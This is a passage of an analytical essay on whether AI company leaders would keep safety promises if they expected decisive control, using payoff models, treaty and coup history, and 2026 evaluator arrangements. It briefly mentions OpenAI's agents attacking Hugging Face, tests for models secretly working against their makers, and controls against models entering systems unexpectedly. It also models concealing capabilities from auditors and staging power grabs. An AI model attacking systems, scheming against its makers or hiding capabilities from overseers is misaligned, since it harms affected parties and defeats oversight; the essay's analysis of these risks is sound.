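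The parties could instead build an enforcer together, such as a military force run by AI systems designed only to uphold the agreement. Human enforcers on this scale have been impractical because nothing would be more valuable to capture. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI could resist capture and be easier to verify. Countries might also merge some functions, as European Union members did, so that leaving would be damaging. Forethought is unsure whether such agreements are possible but is more hopeful than not, and warns that decision-makers may find the mechanisms too strange to trust.

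*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives less reason for hope. It suggests that a good commitment method should work for many kinds of agreement, not depend on one particular AI design, and use up less than the parties gain from cooperating. None of the methods in the post clearly meets all three conditions.

AI systems might inspect each other's code to check whether they would keep an agreement, but modern systems consist of networks that even their makers struggle to understand, and a system could have prepared a betrayal elsewhere before the inspection. A much more powerful AI could judge whether the others were honest. It would have to stay well ahead of them as they improved, and the effort could outweigh the benefits of the agreements. Simple automatic devices are easier to check, but they can't represent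 a complicated agreement, and Cold War warning systems nearly caused nuclear launches by mistake.

The post also argues that promises to cooperate are easier to make credible than threats, because verification takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help. This makes it harder for a leader's opponents to prove that they would retaliate, though less so if both sides had accepted the retaliation as part of a deal they wanted to work.

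According to the post, repeated dealings can't replace these mechanisms if the stakes keep rising, because nearly everyone prefers to be honest while the stakes are low. A commenter replied that early dealings still let the parties arrange for many small decisions, rather than a few large ones, to determine the outcome. This arrangement resembles iterated growth, and it would have to begin before one side was far ahead.

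### Whether turning on the losers sets a precedent

Partners might restrain a would-be winner for fear of being left behind next. Tom Davidson considers this in the Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy and growth favoured the larger group, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Repeated bare majorities would shrink the group to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Someone invited to join the first 51 therefore has good reason to refuse and to help punish whoever suggested it.

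Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them:

- **Appetite for risk.** People stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely.
- **Ideology.** A group of democracies might exclude dictatorships and reasonably expect that no smaller group of them would find an equally strong reason to exclude the rest.
- **Binding commitments.** Members might use AI to commit themselves never to split again.
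- **Government power.** If the winner is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from breaking away from the other.

He finds the replies about ideology and government power the most convincing. Ideology does bind people, but movements united against a common enemy have often divided once it was gone. A government can prevent a split among companies, but its citizens would still have to worry about the government itself, particularly if it no longer needed their work. The reply about binding commitments supports the objection equally well, since a technology that could hold 51 people together could hold all 100 together and make the first exclusion impossible. The precedent objection is therefore a good reason for middling powers to cooperate early, but it helps much less if a single state or company can win without partners.

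### Promises across a large gap in power

Even agreements that looked binding have often failed when one side became much stronger. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux, who refused it because they wanted the land back. The Sioux could turn to a court, but it belonged to the United States, and its ruling came a century after Congress took the land.

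Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Other states punished Russia with sanctions and sent weapons to Ukraine, at considerable cost to themselves. The prospect of punishment had not deterred the invasion, perhaps because the response in 2014 had been mild. Both examples are broken promises, so they can't show how often strong parties keep their word. Rich countries, for instance, regularly repay small foreign lenders who could never force them to. But they also expect to borrow again, and a final period would remove that kind of reason.

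An agreement with an AI leader is therefore safer if it transfers something of value at the start. Forethought notes that nobody can put wealth in escrow before it exists, and that common-law courts generally don't let people sign away income from contracts that don't exist yet. Company shares avoid part of this problem because they already carry a claim on future profits. When OpenAI restructured, its non-profit parent received a stake of about 26 per cent. If the company became enormously rich, the non-profit would not have to rely on a promise of generosity, but its claim would still depend on the courts' power to enforce it against the company.

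## What leaders expect, and how far reputation restrains them now

A leader decides whether to break a promise before any punishment comes, so only the punishment they expect can restrain them. The terms in the condition for restraint, rL > g + Vw/(1 − w), are therefore the leader's own estimates of the chance (w) and value (V) of near-total control, the ordinary gain (g), and the likelihood (r) and size (L) of a later loss. Even if all four premises of the reply were true, they would not restrain a leader who didn't believe them.

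### Belief and fact in deterrence

Karl Mueller makes this point about states in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He concludes that whether a government attacks a rival's AI projects depends less on the speed and consequences of AGI than on what decision-makers believe about them. Even if a disarming first strike is technically infeasible, as Fearon thinks, a government might go to war because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of one. The editors call this the gap between strategic reality and strategic perception.

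The same gap can exist for the head of an AI company. Suppose, with the earlier numbers (V = 100, g = 1, L = 10, r = 0.5), that the true chance of near-total control is 0.5 per cent but the leader believes it is 5 per cent. The leader expects to gain 1.2 by defecting, and so defects, though the real expected payoff is about −3.5. Rivals and courts will probably still exist and may well punish the leader, but the threat of punishment will not have prevented the defection. Until the expected control fails to arrive, the leader behaves just as they would in a real final period.

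A leader can also overestimate the chance of punishment. If the others would in fact punish one defection in twenty, but the leader thinks they would punish one in two, the leader expects an ordinary defection to bring a loss of 4, when on average it would bring a gain of 0.5. The leader therefore keeps the promise. This restraint is useful but fragile, since every leader who sees a competitor break a promise without consequences has a reason to lower their own estimate.

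Errors matter more when there are several leaders. If each of five had an independent 10 per cent chance of overrating their prospects badly enough to defect, the chance that at least one would do so is 41 per cent. Errors are also likely to lean towards optimism. Mueller notes that companies and people in the AI business have strong incentives to play up what AGI will do, because it encourages investment, and a chief executive who has spent years telling investors that the prize is enormous may come to believe it.

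Leaders may also be cautious. Mueller notes that deterrence has often succeeded and that leaders usually dislike knowingly taking large risks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect that nobody with a temporary lead in AI will know how large it is or how long it will last, which makes dramatic moves less attractive. But in the model, a leader who thinks w is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent makes the same choice as one who is certain that it is 5 per cent, because only the average counts. Uncertainty restrains leaders who dislike risk or can wait to learn more, but it does little to restrain those who fear that the opportunity will close.

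### Low, middle and high estimates

The only explicit forecast of a decisive outcome discussed earlier implies a chance of about 40 per cent, given that humanity survives. The table uses that figure in the inequality, along with 5 and 80 per cent, which are invented to give a lower and a higher case. It then converts the chance that somebody wins into w, the chance that a particular leader does, using the two views of the race from the earlier estimate. At 5, 40 and 80 per cent, w is 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6 per cent for a modest leader, who sees their company as one of five equal contenders, and 0.6, 5 and 10 per cent for a confident leader, who gives their company an even chance of beating the other companies.

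| Leader's view of the race | Value of control (V) | Low (5%) | Middle (40%) | High (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 100 | restrained | restrained | restrained |
| Modest | 1,000 | restrained | defects | defects |
| Confident | 20 | restrained | restrained | restrained |
| Confident | 100 | restrained | defects | defects |
| Confident | 1,000 | defects | defects | defects |

The estimated chance that the world will have one winner changes the conclusion in two of the five rows, in both cases between 5 and 40 per cent. Raising it from 40 to 80 per cent changes nothing. How much a leader wants control, and how highly they rate their own chances, are therefore better guides to whether they will keep their word than a more accurate forecast of whether there will be one winner.

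A high estimate of the chance of a decisive outcome does matter for leaders who act out of fear. For the modest leader with V at 100, defecting has an expected payoff of about −2.3 when a decisive outcome is 80 per cent likely. If a rival's victory would be worth −20 to this leader, defecting becomes worthwhile once it lowers the chance of that victory by about 12 percentage points, a large but possible reduction. When a decisive outcome is only 5 per cent likely, even ruling out a rival's victory would be worth only 1, much less than the expected loss of 3.9 from defecting. A leader who believes that a single winner is unlikely therefore has no defensive reason to break promises and little reason to do so out of ambition.

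### Dropping a pledge, hiding a capability, seizing power

The calculations so far used the same gain and penalty for every kind of defection, which leaves out most of what matters in practice. When a company abandons a safety pledge, people usually notice the policy change. The company gains a few months of speed or saves some money. Because most pledges are voluntary, the penalty is usually bad press. Abandoning the pledge barely affects anyone's ability to punish the company later.

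Concealing capabilities is harder to detect and may do more to protect the leader from punishment. A company that secretly built a much stronger system could avoid regulation and keep rivals and governments from reacting until it was too late. Mueller argues that threats of retaliation deter an attack poorly when the attacker expects it to stay secret, though he adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. That limit applies less to a hidden lead in AI, because the leader gives up little by hiding it and the lead may grow. Concealment is also hard to distinguish from ordinary secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives reasonable reasons to withhold information about models, including that it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

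A power grab has the largest possible gain and the largest possible sanction. A leader may prepare it in secret but can't hide the attempt. The table uses invented numbers to compare the three defections, and includes a second version of concealment in which outside auditors raise the chance of discovery and punishment from 10 to 40 per cent.

| Defection | Gain (g) | Chance of punishment (r) | Loss (L) | Chance of control (w) | Expected payoff if V = 100 | Expected payoff if V = 1,000 |
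|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a pledge | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Concealing capabilities | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Concealing them from auditors | 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 1% | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| Attempting a power grab | 0 | 0.95 | 50 | 5% | −40 | 4.9 |

Dropping a pledge is worthwhile for nearly anyone because the penalties are small, although the harm may be modest too. Auditors determine whether concealment is worthwhile if the leader values control at 100, and they might also reduce w by warning others in time. An attempted power grab is a very bad bet for most people until they put the chance of success at about 32 per cent if V is 100, or 4.5 per cent if V is 1,000. Only very large errors in the numbers would change the order of these three options, but the right-hand column shows that the order matters little to someone who wants control badly enough.

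A failed power grab is the worst outcome for the leader. It brings no ordinary gain to offset the loss, whereas a company that drops a pledge keeps the months it saved. It is clear who made the attempt and that it was deliberate. The attempt threatens everyone, so governments and rivals that would have left others to punish a lesser offence have their own reasons to act. They are also unlikely to settle, because a promise of future payments means little from someone who has just tried to make promises unenforceable. Once the attempt is known, the leader has little more to lose by continuing, so the threat of punishment can only work beforehand.

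A failed coup doesn't always end a leader's chances of taking power. Hugo Chávez led an unsuccessful coup in Venezuela in 1992, spent two years in prison, received a pardon and won the presidency in 1998. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that Venezuela was the best example of an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on their power one at a time. A careful leader would probably prefer that method, because each step can look like a much milder defection, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that a power grab has happened.

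### What the leaders promised in 2026

Since 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 the company adopted a new version without that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A leader who sees institutions this way has some reason to doubt that they would punish anyone in time, though Amodei was complaining about their slowness, not planning to exploit it.

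On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to keep building it safely. As warning signs, he cited early indications of AI that improves itself and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, his three-step plan included giving outside evaluators the kind of access to a company's models that its employees have. He also wanted antitrust waivers so that companies could legally coordinate.

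Altman replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same". He wrote on the 13th that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed that a slower pace was needed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse slower development. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms that would make the idea "more than just talk". Others, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives.

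Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. He cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later he joined the others at the White House to sign the accord on superintelligence, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

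### What had become of the promises by December

The promise about evaluators is the easiest to check, because two companies made nearly the same promise and then acted differently. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

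Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish anything. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their makers; Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under rules that limited its access. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the agreed access and OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training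 by trial and reward).

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

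OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. It had also dismissed three safety employees, who then said they were worried that it was backing away from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His description fits the published terms fairly well, though he may hold a grudge over his dismissal.

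The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar but more sympathetic verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He credited the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but thought it fell short of what Altman promised. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as support for its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. OpenAI would have kept its word by the standard of the accord, but had delivered about half of what Altman's post promised.

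The promises about pace have no such yardstick, since nobody who endorsed a slower pace in September said how slow. On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports him saying that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving. Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

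OpenAI's leaders answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The company also published figures on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that the industry could use perplexity to track its pace. But Mowshowitz's *AI #197* recounts that by early December OpenAI had released a new leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The release broke no specific promise, and neither would the next one. Because OpenAI's pledge contained no number, it was easy to make, and punishing the company for breaking it would be hard.

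The accord's main deadlines hadn't arrived yet. Besides hiring the auditors, the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They also agreed to set minimum standards for these controls by 31 January, according to CNA. A company that misses a date will lose face, and may also lose the argument against making the accord law.

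### What breaking and keeping promises cost

Dropping its pledge seems to have cost Anthropic little money. In November, nine months later, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. It might have raised more had it kept the pledge, and it may have lost staff and customers by dropping it, but no visible penalty comes close to that sum. OpenAI's retreat on access brought critical news coverage and complaints from researchers. California sued the company in November over its safety record, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, but the suit concerned the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents rather than access.

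Keeping promises sometimes did companies more harm than breaking them, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the antitrust suit over the slowdown show. Delaying a flagship model by six weeks is also expensive for a company with Anthropic's debts and spending plans. A calculating leader who looked back on 2026 would have learned that abandoning a voluntary pledge brings little punishment. But that evidence comes from small sanctions in an ordinary year, and it is almost no guide to what would follow a power grab.

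### Which expectations fit the leaders' conduct

Some of what happened looks like reputational restraint. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week Anthropic announced terms that gave up its veto over METR's findings. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations, so the report may not have been the cause, but the timing fits a company that minds being seen to censor its auditors. Altman's quick promise to match Amodei's is also easier to explain if he thought the public, officials or his own staff would hold a refusal against him.

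A leader who believed a final period was coming, and so expected to be out of reach of punishment soon, would make generous promises that fell due later and concede as little as possible in the meantime. OpenAI's narrow access for evaluators fits that pattern. So does Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as his critics read it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads it as a commitment to keep racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. A leader who reasons this way thinks that falling behind can't be put right afterwards, which is close to believing in a final period.

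Each of these acts also has a more ordinary explanation. Companies protect trade secrets whether or not they expect to gain global control. Anthropic's February policy fits a belief that the race will be decisive, but it also fits an ordinary firm that won't hold back while its competitors go ahead. The lead condition is some evidence against a plan to seize control, because it kept open the option of pausing when Anthropic was well ahead, which is when someone with such a plan would least want to stop. Fear of accidents could explain the six-week delay without any concern for reputation.

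A promise is the best evidence of a leader's intentions when a leader who expected a final period, after which no one could punish them, would be reluctant to make it. Calling for a law is weaker evidence, because such a leader would expect to escape the law. In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation and insisted that only law could ensure widespread compliance. The principles include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei may be completely sincere, but a cynical leader could make the same proposal with little to lose. Anthropic's arrangement with six outsiders, who have company laptops, is better evidence because they could discover a hidden capability this winter. However, Anthropic chose them and could presumably end the arrangement.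 No leader had yet given outsiders anything they could use against the company that it couldn't take back.

### Whether belief in a single winner fulfils itself

If leaders' expectations matter this much, the claim that transformative AI is a final period might become true because people act on it, for example by speeding up the race. In the RAND model with the earlier values, a country that accelerates alone gains a quarter of the difference between winning and losing, and loses 1 from the shared risk. If it thinks the difference is 3, it prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other country to do the same, but if it thinks the difference is 8, it accelerates whatever the other does, even if the technology is the same.

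A race doesn't by itself produce a winner, however. If both countries accelerate equally, each still has an even chance of coming first, but both have taken on more risk. The belief would be self-fulfilling only if faster progress made a given lead more decisive. That could happen, since a lead of a few months matters much more when output doubles quickly. Racing towards an intelligence explosion might therefore create the conditions the racers feared, even if neither side pulled ahead at first.

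The belief might also provoke others to strike. Mueller considers a preventive attack the most relevant path from the AI race to war. A government that expects its rival to win and become far more powerful might try to stop it in time, by methods ranging from missiles to sabotage and assassination. He compares Chinese leaders who foresaw a decisive loss to Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war out of desperation. But a successful attack would set the leader back and make a single winner less likely, so the belief would have caused a catastrophe and turned out to be false.

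Fear of a decisive outcome can also make people more careful. The endorsements of September 2026 came from leaders who had just seen signs of self-improving AI, and a shared fear of losing everything is, in principle, a reason to agree on limits. But governments may not all expect a decisive outcome. Mueller notes that Beijing might be content to follow closely behind and exploit American discoveries, or might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, while Miles Brundage thinks that speed is itself the danger. Their disagreement depends partly on whether competitors will stay transparent, and the quarrels over evaluators in 2026 give Kreps's argument too little support.

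Many Americans may be wrong to assume that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead if American companies slowed down, and much of the case for racing also rests on this assumption. ChinaTalk disputes it, partly because Chinese companies would have less to copy and partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a step took ten times more, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about a third of a step. Slowing down would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it. This estimate applies to the whole country, and a single company that slowed down alone could still lose its place to an American rival.

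Coups provide the clearest examples of self-fulfilling beliefs. Davidson told Filan about the book *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army is already with them. In one common tactic, they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait for someone to object. A tenth of the army can win if each of the other soldiers believes that the rest have accepted the result.

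Something similar could happen around an AI company. If engineers, investors and officials each expected one company to win and everyone else to go along with it, few of them would want to oppose it openly, and they might never use the leverage they still had. They might resist if they expected others to resist too. According to Davidson, a military government in Ghana eventually gave up power because too much of society refused to cooperate, so an expectation of victory wasn't enough to keep it in power. That check would be weaker if AI could replace the people who refused.
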